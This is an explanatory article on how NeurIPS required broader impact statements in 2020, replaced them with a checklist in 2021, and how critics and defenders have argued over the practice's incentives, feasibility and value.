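# The debate over NeurIPS broader impact statements

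## What NeurIPS required in 2020 and how the rule changed

A broader impact statement is a section of a research paper on the ethical aspects of the work and its possible consequences for society, positive and negative. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest conferences in machine learning, made the section compulsory for every paper. The requirement drew praise and criticism. In 2021 a new team of organisers replaced it with a checklist on responsible research practice.

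Machine learning researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences, so a rule at NeurIPS affects a large part of the field. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers submitted over 9,400 full papers in 2020, after five years of growth at roughly 40% a year. Other researchers decide through peer review which papers to accept. Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), each reviewer read about four to six papers without knowing who had written them, and scored each from 1 to 10. An area chair led the reviewers' discussion and made an initial decision with a senior area chair. The program chairs, who run each year's call for papers, reviewing and acceptance decisions, made the final decision.

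### The 2018 proposal

The idea of using peer review to bring out the harms of computing research came from a group at the Future of Computing Academy, part of the Association for Computing Machinery. Brent Hecht of Northwestern University and eleven co-authors published it as a blog post in 2018 and later reissued it as a paper, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). They complained that computer scientists habitually advertised the benefits of their work and almost never mentioned its harms. They listed the threat of automation to jobs, the threat of fake audio and video to democratic debate, crowdwork platforms that paid some workers less than the minimum wage, thousands of additional road deaths from mobile phones, and a rapid decline in privacy. They compared the habit to a medical literature that reports what a treatment cures and leaves out the side effects.

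The group proposed that reviewers require papers and grant proposals to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Authors should support each claimed impact with references to earlier research, inside or outside computing, or to reputable journalism. The group suggested starting with a lenient threshold for "reasonable", under which authors should address any harm relevant to the paper that had received significant press coverage. They could do so in a short section near the end, next to the limitations, and could add what laws or further technology might reduce the harm. For example, the inventor of a new crowdwork system would discuss low pay, try to design the system so that it did not depend on low pay, or argue for minimum wage laws that cover such work.

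Hecht and colleagues distinguished between doing more harm than good and concealing harm. They would still publish a paper whose harms outweighed its benefits, even if authors and reviewers agreed that they did, and leave the research community to count a record of such projects against the researcher in hiring and promotion. They were stricter about grant proposals, since nobody is entitled to public money for research against the public interest. They would punish concealment immediately. They wrote that reviewers following their advice would reject a typical paper that predicts illness from social media data without mentioning privacy and discrimination.

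They also foresaw most of the objections. They answered the complaint that nobody can predict how people will use a technology by arguing that authors already make such predictions whenever they promise benefits, and that many bad uses had been obvious years ahead. They recognized that authors and reviewers might disagree about what counts as negative, but answered that in many cases authors need only list the impacts, without agreeing on whether they are negative. They conceded that some papers would bear an unfair share of the burden while standards settled. They also expected some authors to use boilerplate that could go into any paper unchanged, and thought even that would improve on the near-total silence of the time.

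### The statement

The four program chairs of 2020, Hsuan-Tien Lin, Maria-Florina Balcan, Raia Hadsell and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, adopted a milder version. To provide "a balanced perspective", NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required all authors to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work". The statement had to cover the work's "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and authors were asked to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. It did not count towards the eight-page limit on the main text, and authors could put it on the extra pages, before the references. It was required in both the version sent to reviewers and the final paper.

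In a list of frequently asked questions, the chairs allowed authors to opt out by writing only that a discussion of broader impact did not apply (NeurIPS, 2020). They could do this if their work was "very theoretical" or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen". The second condition could cover many papers, because much machine learning research concerns methods with no single use. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) found that 27% of the 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings had algorithms as their subject area, against 10% for theory. The paper template was looser still, because it let authors state that the section was not applicable to them if they believed so.

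The same list offered model sentences. A theoretical paper could include the sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." For a method or application with a reasonable chance of wider effects, the list gave authors three unfinished sentences to complete. They would name a potential positive impact, say that the work "may have some negative consequences because…", and warn of what might follow if the system failed. For fuller guidance, the chairs sent authors to the proposal by Hecht and colleagues, a blog post from the Centre for the Governance of AI (a research group), and one published paper as an example. Ashurst and colleagues counted 191 words in that paper's statement.

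In question 11 of the review form, reviewers had to answer yes, no or "only partially" to whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work, including its potential negative implications. The form repeated the rule but gave no other standard for what counted as adequate. Reviewers gave the overall score separately, and the chairs assured authors that no paper could be rejected solely because of its broader impact section. Under the 2018 proposal, by contrast, a poor account of the harms would itself have been a reason to reject a paper.

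Other institutions already asked researchers about the effects of their work. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) compares the NeurIPS rule with two of the main existing requirements. Institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects, assess risks to those subjects before a study begins. Funding bodies such as the US National Science Foundation also ask in advance, and about much wider effects, but their wording mostly invites applicants to describe benefits. NeurIPS asked nearly all authors about wide effects, good and bad, after the research was complete. An author who discovered a problem while writing the statement could report it or choose the next project differently, but it was late to redesign the current one.

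### The ethics review

NeurIPS introduced a second procedure in the same year, and much of the confusion about the rule comes from mixing the two. The chairs announced in the call that they might reject a submission on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, giving as examples work that introduces or worsens unfair bias and work whose main aim is to hurt people. This was a judgement on the research itself, separate from the requirement to write a statement about it.

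The ethics review began with question 12 on the review form, which asked whether the submission raised potential ethical concerns. A reviewer who answered yes had to explain briefly and was not supposed to let the answer affect the score. If the area chair shared the concern, the paper could go to a separate group of reviewers with expertise in both ethics and machine learning. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, said in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020) that ordinary reviewers would judge only the technical contribution, and that acceptance of a flagged paper would also depend on a positive assessment from this second group. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, chaired the ethics review, which Bengio, Raji and colleagues later called a pilot in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics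 Review Process* (2021).

Grading the impact statement and flagging ethical concerns were formally separate procedures, but they were harder for an author to tell apart in the spring of 2020. NeurIPS required the statement, had reviewers grade it and promised that no paper would be rejected on that grade alone, but it did not explain what the grade was for. The call also listed "potential impact" among the scoring criteria without specifying whether that meant impact on science or on society. The same reviewer read the statement at question 11 and decided at question 12 whether to raise an ethical concern. An author who candidly described a dangerous use of the work therefore had some reason to fear being flagged for it, and the surest way to avoid that was to write something bland. The rules did not tell reviewers to penalise candour, but they also did not tell them to reward it until the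 organisers added that instruction a year later.

In their analysis of the 2020 reviewing process, as relayed by Prunkl and colleagues, the program chairs said they sent ethics reviewers only papers that had both an ethical flag and strong technical reviews. Of these 13 papers, the chairs rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the broader impact section or remove problematic data sets. The 13 papers were about 0.14% of submissions, but that is a poor measure of how often reviewers saw ethical problems, since flagged papers with weak technical reviews never reached the ethics reviewers. The condition about revising the section is also the only visible link between the impact statement requirement and the ethics review. A poor statement could not by itself get a paper rejected, but an ethics review could result in a required rewrite. The chairs also reported that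 about 9% of submissions had no broader impact section at all, which is different from opting out by including a section that says it does not apply.

*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) wrongly says that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds in 2020 and gained that power in 2021. The 2020 call explicitly reserved that power, and the chairs' figures include four rejections on ethical grounds, which VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2020) also reported at the time. The error probably comes from retelling the promise about the broader impact section as a promise about ethics in general.

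### The checklist of 2021

In March 2021, that year's program chairs, Alina Beygelzimer, Yann Dauphin, Percy Liang and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, announced that authors no longer had to write a separate section. They had read authors' answers to a survey about the 2020 conference, followed a workshop on broader impacts held there, looked at what other research communities were doing and consulted researchers inside and outside NeurIPS. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on how to do research responsibly and more flexibility in how they wrote about it. They praised the 2020 requirement and the ethics review as "a huge step forward" and did not give poor statements as a reason for the change. They could also use the reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS had introduced in 2019 as a model.

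The new compulsory paper checklist included a question about societal impact alongside others on limitations, code, data and research ethics. Authors answered yes, no or "n/a", and could add a short justification and point to the relevant part of the paper. The impact question was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Beygelzimer and colleagues suggested considering disinformation, surveillance, the environmental cost of training huge models, fairness, privacy and security. They preferred a yes, but accepted a no in some cases and did not treat it as grounds for rejection. They built the checklist into the paper template so that authors would see it while still writing, and told reviewers to reward authors who were open about limitations and harms.

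Two details of the new rule changed authors' incentives. The question no longer covered positive impacts, so authors could not answer it with a paragraph on benefits. Any discussion of harms also now counted toward the page limit. The chairs raised that limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra space for societal impact first, but authors could use it for another experiment instead.

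Ethics review continued separately. Ethics reviewers gave advice, authors could see and answer their comments, and only the program chairs could reject a paper on ethical grounds, a step they reserved for extreme cases. The process soon covered many more papers than the 13 in 2020. Liu and colleagues counted 50 papers with public ethics reviews in 2021 and another 215 whose reviews stayed private. In 2023 reviewers flagged 502 papers, or 3.77% of submissions, according to NeurIPS (2023). These later totals include papers that the 2020 filter would have removed, so the increase is not evidence that research became more troubling.

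### What NeurIPS asks now

The 2021 arrangement is still broadly in place. Both NeurIPS (2025), in its FAQ for authors, and NeurIPS (2026), in its main-track handbook, tell authors that they don't need a section titled "broader impacts" but should still consider potential negative impacts. They may discuss these anywhere in the paper, within the nine-page limit. The checklist is still compulsory, and is now backed by a Code of Ethics, which the conference released in draft in 2022 and published in 2023. Under the code, authors should disclose the known or anticipated consequences of their research, either in the checklist or in a separate section. The code covers safety, surveillance, discrimination and environmental damage, among other things, and bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. NeurIPS may reject papers that violate the code, or revoke their published status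 later.

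## The critics' case: superficial, speculative, unqualified and burdensome

Some of the main objections to impact statements are older than the NeurIPS rule. A few months after Hecht and colleagues published their proposal, Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age* (August 2018) reported a long and combative thread about it on the forum Hacker News. "Engineers are not philosophers and should not be placed in this role," one commenter wrote. Researchers who opposed greater oversight told Axios that they could not guess whether someone would misuse their work. After NeurIPS made the statements compulsory, critics added that authors had little reason to write them honestly and that writing them wasted authors' time.

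These critics can agree on what is wrong with the statements and still want opposite remedies. Some wanted conferences to leave ethics alone, while others wanted conferences to do much more and saw a paragraph at the end of a paper as a poor substitute.

### Authors gain nothing by candour

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, worked through the incentives in a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* (2020). She does not publish at NeurIPS, and she supported getting computer scientists to think harder about the downsides of what they build. Her argument has four premises:

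- NeurIPS would not reject a paper solely for a weak statement, so authors had little to gain from a strong one.
- NeurIPS could reject a paper because of ethical concerns about the research.
- Some authors know of a risk that reviewers would miss, because they have spent longer thinking about the topic.
- If such an author describes the risk, a reviewer may flag the paper for it.

She concluded that an author in this position would find it "slightly safer" to keep it to themselves. The promise about the statement would not help, because the paper would formally be rejected for the research, even if the statement had "handed over the matches that started the fire".

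To estimate the incentive roughly, suppose that describing the risk creates a 5% chance of an ethics review. (The 5% is invented for illustration and is not Hullman's figure.) In 2020 NeurIPS rejected four of the 13 papers that went to its ethics reviewers and accepted seven on condition of changes. Describing the risk therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points (0.05 × 4/13) to the chance of rejection and about 2.7 points (0.05 × 7/13) to the chance of conditional acceptance. Omitting the risk adds nothing to either chance, provided that reviewers would have missed it.

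Only papers with strong technical reviews reached the ethics reviewers, so these figures apply to an author whose paper would probably have been accepted. NeurIPS accepted about a fifth of submissions, and for an average author the added risk of rejection would be nearer 0.3 percentage points. The 13 papers may also have had worse problems than the ones authors would volunteer. On these assumptions, disclosing a risk makes rejection only slightly more likely, but that can be enough to deter authors when disclosure brings no reward. The argument is weaker for risks that a reviewer would notice anyway, since an author may do better by addressing those first. If it is right, authors would stay silent mainly about obscure risks, which only they could have reported.

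Hullman also had trouble working out what the statements were for. From the organisers' announcements and conference workshops, she gathered several aims: practice in ethical reflection, more balanced papers, ideas for research that would reduce harms, and data on how researchers respond to an ethics prompt. Advocates often called the statements an experiment. If the aim is reflection, authors can be frank without much worry. But some talks suggested to her that the statements were meant to help others judge which technologies to pursue, in which case frank authors would be supplying evidence against their own work.

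Authors in industry have a further reason for caution. Prunkl and colleagues point out that an employer may want to play down risks that threaten its sales or expose it to lawsuits. They expect authors under such pressure to write about minor risks instead.

The checklist has not removed the temptation to fill in the form quickly. Its impact question now covers positive as well as negative effects again. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a paper on using language models in peer review, says in its answer about the Code of Ethics that it identified no negative societal impacts, but its next answer names two: people could game the system by farming citations, and reviewers could rely too heavily on automated scores. This is the kind of box-filling the critics expected, though one paper is little evidence of how common it is.

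### Nobody can foresee the effects of a general method

Many NeurIPS papers describe a method with no single use. To predict its effect on society, an author must guess which applications other people will build and then what those applications will do. Prunkl and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to the requirement, call the first step notoriously difficult and say the second is hard even for social scientists and ethicists who specialise in it. If so, much of what authors write will be invention. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one researcher said in the survey reported in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020).

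The objection is much stronger for some papers than for others. Axios quoted Zhedong Zheng, a doctoral student at the University of Technology Sydney, who said of malicious users, "We cannot control them." Zheng worked on re-identification, which tracks a person across footage from different cameras. A government could use it for mass surveillance, and a mother could use it to find a lost child at an amusement park. Both uses are easy to foresee. Zheng complained that he could not prevent the bad one, but the rule only required authors to describe consequences, not to prevent them.

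Joseph Redmon was a doctoral student at the University of Washington when a member of the military approached him at a conference, excited about using his computer-vision algorithm to analyse drone footage. In a later paper, Redmon added a note about researchers' duty to consider harm. His case supports both sides a little, because he could see the problem without a theory of society, but only after someone told him about it.

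The objection is hard to answer when a paper presents a proof or a faster optimisation method. In The Spectator's *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020), Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, complained that every paper on speeding up an algorithm now needed a section on the "social goods and evils of this obscure technical advance". He did not mention that such papers could often opt out. The reply from Hecht and colleagues, that authors happily predict benefits, is also weak here, because those authors could become consistent by making no predictions at all.

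### Machine learning researchers lack the training

Even where the effects of machine learning research are foreseeable, the researchers may not be qualified to assess them. Some respondents to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey said they did not feel qualified to address the broader impact of their work. Prunkl and colleagues argue that, similarly, few people would ask an ethicist to add a section on whether a computer could feasibly implement some concept of fairness.

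Hullman returned to the subject in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024). She found it contradictory to say that the consequences of research are obscure enough to need careful reflection, yet expect people who have never considered them to describe them well. Priyanka Nanayakkara, who read a draft, pointed out that the requirement assumes authors are uniquely placed to comment on harms before anyone deploys the work. Hullman partly agreed, since authors know the details better than most critics. But knowing how a method works is only half of what the task requires, and she thought it did not solve the problems of training and incentives.

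The best evidence for this objection comes from nanoscience. Prunkl and colleagues describe a pilot study in which Richard Owen and Nicola Goldberg examined funding applications to a British research council. Applicants had to submit a register of potential environmental, health and societal impacts, along with any ethical concerns. Very few discussed environmental impacts, none discussed future effects on society, and most kept to fairly minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, these applicants said they had lacked guidance on how to assess impacts and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who dealt with larger impacts had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

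The applicants were explicitly asked about risks before their research began, when they could still have changed their plans. NeurIPS authors in 2020 worked under less favourable conditions, with a finished project and a conference deadline. But the better applications show that researchers can do the task with help, so the pilot is stronger evidence against asking untrained people to work alone than against asking at all.

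Reviewers have the same problem. Prunkl and colleagues cite several studies in which institutional review boards reached very different verdicts, even though these boards answer a much narrower question. They also describe a 2015 dispute at SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference, over a study that measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge or consent. After long debates, the programme committee published the paper with a statement at the top flagging the ethical controversy. Reviewers can struggle to apply norms that their field has not settled, and in 2020 machine learning had barely begun to discuss what a good impact statement would contain.

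### The task costs time and breeds resentment

Abuhamad and Rheault, of the Montreal company Element AI, distributed an anonymous survey through researchers' mailing lists, Slack channels and social media, and analysed 50 responses. About three quarters of the respondents, roughly 37 people, had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year, when the conference received more than 9,400 submissions. People chose whether to answer, and the survey did not compare the respondents with NeurIPS authors in general, so its percentages can't be used to estimate how common each opinion was in the field.

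Among the authors surveyed, nearly 84% wrote the statement without help from outside the author team, and the vast majority spent less than two hours on it. One respondent said, "I wasn't particularly rigorous about it." More than 75% of those who had submitted believed that the conference did not consider the statements at all. Almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge their statements, yet 43% were confident or very confident that theirs met the requirement.

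Others resented the task, which one called a burden on "already overworked researchers" and another a "bureaucratic constraint". Another predicted that the statements would become pro forma, because authors could look at earlier papers for "inspiration". But some respondents valued the exercise because it forced researchers to reflect, and nearly half of the submitters found the statement easy to prepare. In the survey, 56% of respondents disagreed with framing the requirement as "broader impact", though a person who dislikes that framing could still want authors to discuss consequences.

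Two hours is little time compared with the months that go into a paper, but even at one hour per submission, authors would have spent over 9,400 hours in total, or around five years of full-time work for one person. Whether that time was wasted depends on what the statements achieved. The complaint about time also conflicts somewhat with the complaint about quality, because careful statements take longer to write. Prunkl and colleagues describe the trade-off in terms of opportunity cost. Before a deadline, an author can spend the next hour on an experiment that may get the paper accepted or on a statement that almost certainly won't, and most will choose the experiment.

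American scientists had made similar complaints about the National Science Foundation, which judges grant applications partly on their broader impacts. Some welcomed the criterion as a prompt to reflect. Others, as Prunkl and colleagues recount, found it inappropriate, confusing or burdensome, and pointed to the low quality of many statements. The foundation could deny funding to applicants who did badly, a stronger incentive than NeurIPS ever attached to its statement, so incentives alone may not be enough to produce good statements.

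### A short statement may do harm

The criticisms so far suggest that, at worst, an impact statement would be useless. Prunkl and colleagues raise the possibility that requiring statements could leave the field worse off than if researchers wrote nothing. They present this as a list of risks to manage and do not call for abolishing the requirement.

The critics' most serious charge is that the exercise trivialises ethics. A proper assessment needs expertise, good theory and careful study of evidence. If a conference accepts a hundred words from people with none of these, researchers may conclude that the subject requires no more, and shallow assessments may become more common than serious ones. Such a short statement can also create a false sense of security. A reader who finds no mention of surveillance may assume that the authors ruled it out, when they may never have considered it.

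A separate section, written last, may also give the false impression that ethics is a formality to complete after the research. Asking each author for a judgement may imply that individual researchers are best placed to make it, although reducing harm usually takes many people and institutions. Prunkl and colleagues also worry that irritation with the statements could turn researchers against responsible research in general, and that the community could polarise along political or institutional lines.

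Critics who say the statements are an afterthought have one close precedent. UK Research and Innovation, the British public funding body, used to require a section called "Pathways to Impact" in grant applications. It dropped the section because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project proposal instead of treating it separately. The decision supports the view that a separate section is the wrong place to discuss impact, but not the view that the topic should be dropped. The case against a separate section is stronger at NeurIPS, where researchers wrote it after doing the research instead of before.

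The other risks are plausible but harder to document. To show that statements create a false sense of security, for instance, someone would have to compare how readers judge the same paper with and without one. The evidence for polarisation is stronger, because a public quarrel broke out within days of the 2020 conference.

### Less ethics in peer review, or more

Domingos started the dispute on Twitter, where, according to GeekWire, he called it alarming that NeurIPS was rejecting papers after ethics reviews and asked, "How do we guard against ideological biases in such reviews?" He mainly objected to the ethics reviews, but in The Spectator he also attacked the impact statements. In Quillette's *Beating Back Cancel Culture* (2021), he described the policy as using "ideological litmus tests" to limit what researchers could publish.

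One of Domingos's two arguments was that a learning algorithm is only a formula, like y = ax + b, and so cannot be prejudiced, which means that efforts to remove bias from it really add bias. Gelman replied in *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms* (2020) that if x is biased, then ax + b will be biased too, and the formula can pass the bias on or make it look respectable. But he thought Domingos was half right, because trying to correct a bias of unknown size can make matters worse.

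The other argument was about procedure, and Gelman's reply does not refute it. If reviewers can reject a paper on ethical grounds, they need standards that authors can read in advance and some safeguard against favouring their own politics. Prunkl and colleagues similarly warn that researchers will resist decisions they believe are driven by political opinion. But this argument is about the power to reject papers, and it is much weaker against a statement that could not by itself lead to rejection.

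The quarrel soon moved on to the conference's name change and to personal insults. The leaders of Domingos's old department criticised him for "downplaying valid concerns over ethics in AI" and for calling people "deranged". Domingos accused them of cowering before a mob. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told GeekWire that considering the ethical impact of research was "absolutely essential", but that Domingos had a point about online attacks and the refusal to allow a free exchange of ideas.

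Other critics think the statement asks too little. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Quartz that there was almost no buffer between conferences and real life, because much of the published work comes from industry and start-ups can pick up open-source code. She has called for statements that explain the biases in the data behind a system, and Hecht wanted a section on harms in funding proposals. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) notes that authors did not have to consult the public or the communities that a technology might harm. It cites a warning by Jacob Metcalf and others that assessments made without such contact can become abstract and miss likely harms.

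Evidence that the statements are superficial therefore does not settle which camp is right, because Domingos could take it as a reason to stop asking for them and Bender as a reason to ask earlier, in more detail and with other people involved.

### Citing the critics instead

In her 2024 post, Hullman proposed a change that would meet several of the objections. Authors would discuss impacts in the related-work section and cite existing critical scholarship instead of brainstorming. They would add their own thoughts only where they saw something the literature had missed. Researchers already know how to find and summarise papers, and how reviewers respond when a relevant one is missing. People who write critical papers also have less reason than they do to say the minimum. And since authors often draft related work early, some might find a problem while they could still act on it. Hullman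 wanted to turn an activity that probably felt "religious" to many authors into one that used their "secular" skills.

A commenter on the post called the idea "a recipe for citation manufacturing and logrolling at scale". The commenter predicted that authors near a deadline would cite any critical paper they could find, even when their own work was too new for a relevant one to exist. Other researchers would rush to write the standard critique of each popular method, and authors would keep copying that citation after better critiques had appeared. The commenter said this already happens in deep learning, and preferred vacuous statements because they only waste time.

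Hullman replied that she was not an advocate of the statements and saw little value in them as they stood, but expected them to stay. She conceded that required citations could create an industry of their own, but was less pessimistic about its scale because she assumed that researchers doing low-risk work could still decline to discuss impacts. That would reduce the number of empty citations, but researchers would again judge the risk of their own work, and those with something to hide would still have a reason to call it low-risk.

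## The defenders' case: reflection, shared norms and better tools

Defenders of the broader impact statement concede much of the criticism. They expected many weak statements at first, and they value the requirement mainly for how it might change researchers' habits over several years. Prunkl and colleagues argue for the requirement but write that success is "by no means guaranteed", that conferences should keep such a rule only if the benefits outweigh the risks and costs, and that a stronger measure might make it unnecessary.

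### How a rule could become a norm

A norm is a practice that members of a community expect of one another and keep up without being forced. Defenders hope that a few years of compulsion could produce one, roughly as follows:

1. Every author has to write something, so nobody looks odd for discussing the harms of their own work.
2. Published statements accumulate, and authors who have never seen a good one can learn from the better examples.
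3. Reviewers read many statements and learn what to expect. They start to notice when a paper on face recognition leaves out surveillance.
4. Authors know the question is coming, so some of them ask it before they choose a project, and teach their students to do the same.

Prunkl and colleagues put much of their hope in the requirement's long-term influence on researchers. They suggest that it could produce a generation who have thought hard about the effects of their work and direct their research accordingly.

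Any of these steps can fail. Authors can copy boilerplate as easily as good examples, and reviewers in 2020 had no standard to learn from. The fourth step matters most, but it is the hardest to observe because a researcher who drops a harmful project publishes no paper about it.

Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) recounts an exchange from the debate over the rule. Maria Skoularidou, a doctoral student at Cambridge, tweeted that the statements might help authors realise whether their work was worth submitting. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, asked for an example, and Joseph Redmon, who created the object-detection algorithm YOLO, offered himself. He had given up computer vision research because its military uses and the threat to privacy had become "impossible to ignore".

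Redmon had stopped before NeurIPS asked for impact statements, so his case shows that thinking about impact can change what a researcher works on, but it doesn't show that requiring a statement has the same effect. He also thought that facial recognition would not be developed if enough researchers considered its risks, which would take a shared norm rather than one researcher's departure. *Code No Evil*, a commentary from DeepLearning.AI, took his departure as a warning that the field could lose more talent, but suggested that he might achieve more by shaping it from within. Redmon has since returned to research and works on machine learning for the environment at the research institute Ai2.

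### What the statements are supposed to achieve

Prunkl and colleagues sort the possible benefits into four groups.

- **Anticipation.** Authors may spot applications and technical risks that others would miss, or spot them sooner. Regulation often lags years behind a new technology, so early notice gives governments more time.
- **Action.** Once people know about a likely harm, researchers can look for a technical remedy or change direction, policymakers can legislate before the damage, and the public can put pressure on companies.
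- **Reflection and awareness.** Writing the statement makes authors think about the people their work may affect, and reading it may do the same for others.
- **Coordination.** A large set of statements would reveal where researchers agree and disagree about risks, and could alert experts in other fields to problems that need study. The nanoscience pilot described earlier gives some evidence that asking about impacts leads to more outreach and work across disciplines.

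Anticipation and coordination depend on good statements, since a policymaker learns nothing from boilerplate. But an author could reflect seriously on a risk, change the next project and still publish a bland statement, for the self-protective reasons Hullman described. Poor statements are therefore weaker evidence against reflection than against the other benefits, which makes the case for reflection harder to refute and harder to prove.

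### Making the statements less thin

Prunkl and colleagues attribute many poor statements to the way NeurIPS set the task, and propose four remedies. Organisers should explain what the statements are for, how long they should be and how reviewers will judge them. They should also give authors and reviewers guidance, with examples and training. This guidance should be specific enough to prevent the bad writing that vague instructions produce, but not so prescriptive that it invites boilerplate. Finally, organisers should reward good statements and discuss the results in public.

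Rewarding good statements is the difficult part. Prunkl and colleagues would let reviewers comment on statements and perhaps reject papers with unsatisfactory ones. That would give authors a reason to make an effort, but it would help only if reviewers could tell a bad statement from a candid one about worrying research. Prizes for good statements, or citations of them by other authors, would avoid this problem, though a few prizes would not change the incentives of most of the thousands of authors who submit.

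Public discussion began in 2020. Partnership on AI's *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* describes a full-day workshop at that year's NeurIPS, with panels on ethics in peer review, harms and publication norms. The organisers chose panels because they thought social media was a poor place for disagreement on the subject.

Defenders can also reply that one year is too short a test. The process depends on examples accumulating and expectations changing, and neither could have got far before NeurIPS dropped the separate section in 2021. Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, come close to this argument in calling for sustained experimentation across the field. They want more research on how authors respond, more conferences trying different procedures, and regular venues for comparing results. They note that NeurIPS, which focuses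 largely on methods and theory, had begun ethics review, while leading computer vision conferences, whose work is closer to applications, had not.

Defenders' request for more time is reasonable only if they also say what would count as failure. Srikumar and colleagues propose checking, as a preliminary measure, whether researchers become more explicit about the downsides of their work. They accept that the exercise could turn into box-ticking. They cite as precedents the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA and the Bermuda meetings of the 1990s on sharing genomic data. These gatherings set norms for a field, so they are better precedents for the common venues defenders call for than for asking each author to write a paragraph.

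Srikumar and colleagues also suggest that conferences might start with voluntary statements, which would let authors practise without a reason to game the process. Evidence from music research suggests that few would write one. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined the 2024 conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval, which gave authors an optional extra page for ethics. Only 37 of 133 papers used it, 29 of them to discuss ethical implications. At another music conference, which required statements, 49 of 50 papers on AI had one. But that conference had asked about funding, conflicts of interest and consent, and most authors wrote about little else.

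Barnett and colleagues still want audio conferences to require an impact statement on a separate page. They would show authors excellent examples and collect the statement with the abstract, a week before the paper is due, so that authors don't write it last. They also urge NeurIPS to reconsider its "long and tedious checklist", which they say doesn't reach readers and leads researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy.

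A more modest option is to repair the checklists. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examines a similar form at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. Authors often skipped the question about risks or gave superficial answers, such as saying that their work had none. The paper recommends that the form reject empty justifications and that reviewers check the risk answer more closely when a submission never discusses risks.

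### Do researchers know enough?

Grosse told Redmon that predicting social effects takes expertise and should be left to specialists. Redmon replied that it was "a really bad argument" to leave the thinking to others because it was hard. Prunkl and colleagues argue more specifically that authors know their own method and field well enough to anticipate what people could build with it and where it will fail. They think authors need help judging how those applications would affect society.

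In 2020, Carolyn Ashurst and others at the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote a guide to help NeurIPS authors. Srikumar and colleagues cite 2020 work by Ashurst and others that divides the problem into three questions: which applications the research makes possible, how people might use them, and what effects those uses could have. An author can often answer the first alone and take the third to a social scientist. Prunkl and colleagues suggested a pool of AI ethics experts whom authors could consult. But most authors in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey had not sought outside help, so making advice available may not be enough.

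Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) question whether researchers can leave broader impacts to others. *Dead Zone of Accountability* argues that machine learning papers already make many claims about social benefits, usually backed only by benchmark performance. It contrasts papers that call face recognition convenient, or close to human performance, with the false arrest of Robert Williams after a recognition error. When researchers don't examine such claims, regulators, journalists and affected communities have to learn the technology and examine the claims themselves.

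This answers the complaint that social questions lie outside a researcher's job, at least for authors who promote the benefits of their work. Those authors could also respond by removing the claims about benefits. Kou and colleagues would not accept that as sufficient in every case, because they think even purely theoretical work can contain implicit social claims. However, that is much harder to show for a proof about convergence rates.

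### Failures of imagination

Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), researchers at New York University and Microsoft, made the most detailed early attempt to work out what authors needed help with. For *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, they read 35 preprints of papers that NeurIPS had accepted that year. They called the requirement "an important step", but much of what they read troubled them.

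Some authors counted only benefits to companies or governments and considered only harms on the scale of war or mass disaster. They overlooked smaller harms to individuals, especially disadvantaged people. Some placed responsibility for harm on malicious users, careless engineers or biased data. Others treated a technical advance as a social benefit in itself and wrote the statement as a sales pitch. Among the better examples, one paper discussed the situation of crowdworkers who review and label data, and another considered how its own remedy might fail. Boyarskaya and colleagues did not count how often each theme appeared, and authors may have revised some statements before publication, so the preprints illustrate the problems but do not show how common they were.

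Boyarskaya and colleagues based their diagnosis on two kinds of forecasting failure described by the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. A failure of nerve is an inability to believe that something new is possible, while a failure of imagination is a picture of the future too poor to capture what will happen. They thought that AI researchers often suffered from failures of imagination but rarely from failures of nerve, since researchers readily believe that AI can solve almost anything.

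Boyarskaya and colleagues briefly give the example of a sentiment classifier, a program that labels text as positive or negative. Developers built such classifiers to assess product reviews, and others later used them to predict suicidal intent. The example is easy to work through using the factors the researchers recommend considering: who is affected, how those people can act on the system, and what harm may follow.

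The original use mostly affects shoppers and sellers. If the classifier misreads a complaint about shoes, someone can reread the review, and the loss is small. The second use affects anyone whose messages the system scans, along with their families and the crisis workers who receive the alerts. People who write the messages may not know the system exists, in which case they cannot correct its mistakes. If it misses someone in crisis, that person may get no help. If it raises a false alarm, a stranger may turn up at the door, and people who hear of this may stop writing honestly about how they feel.

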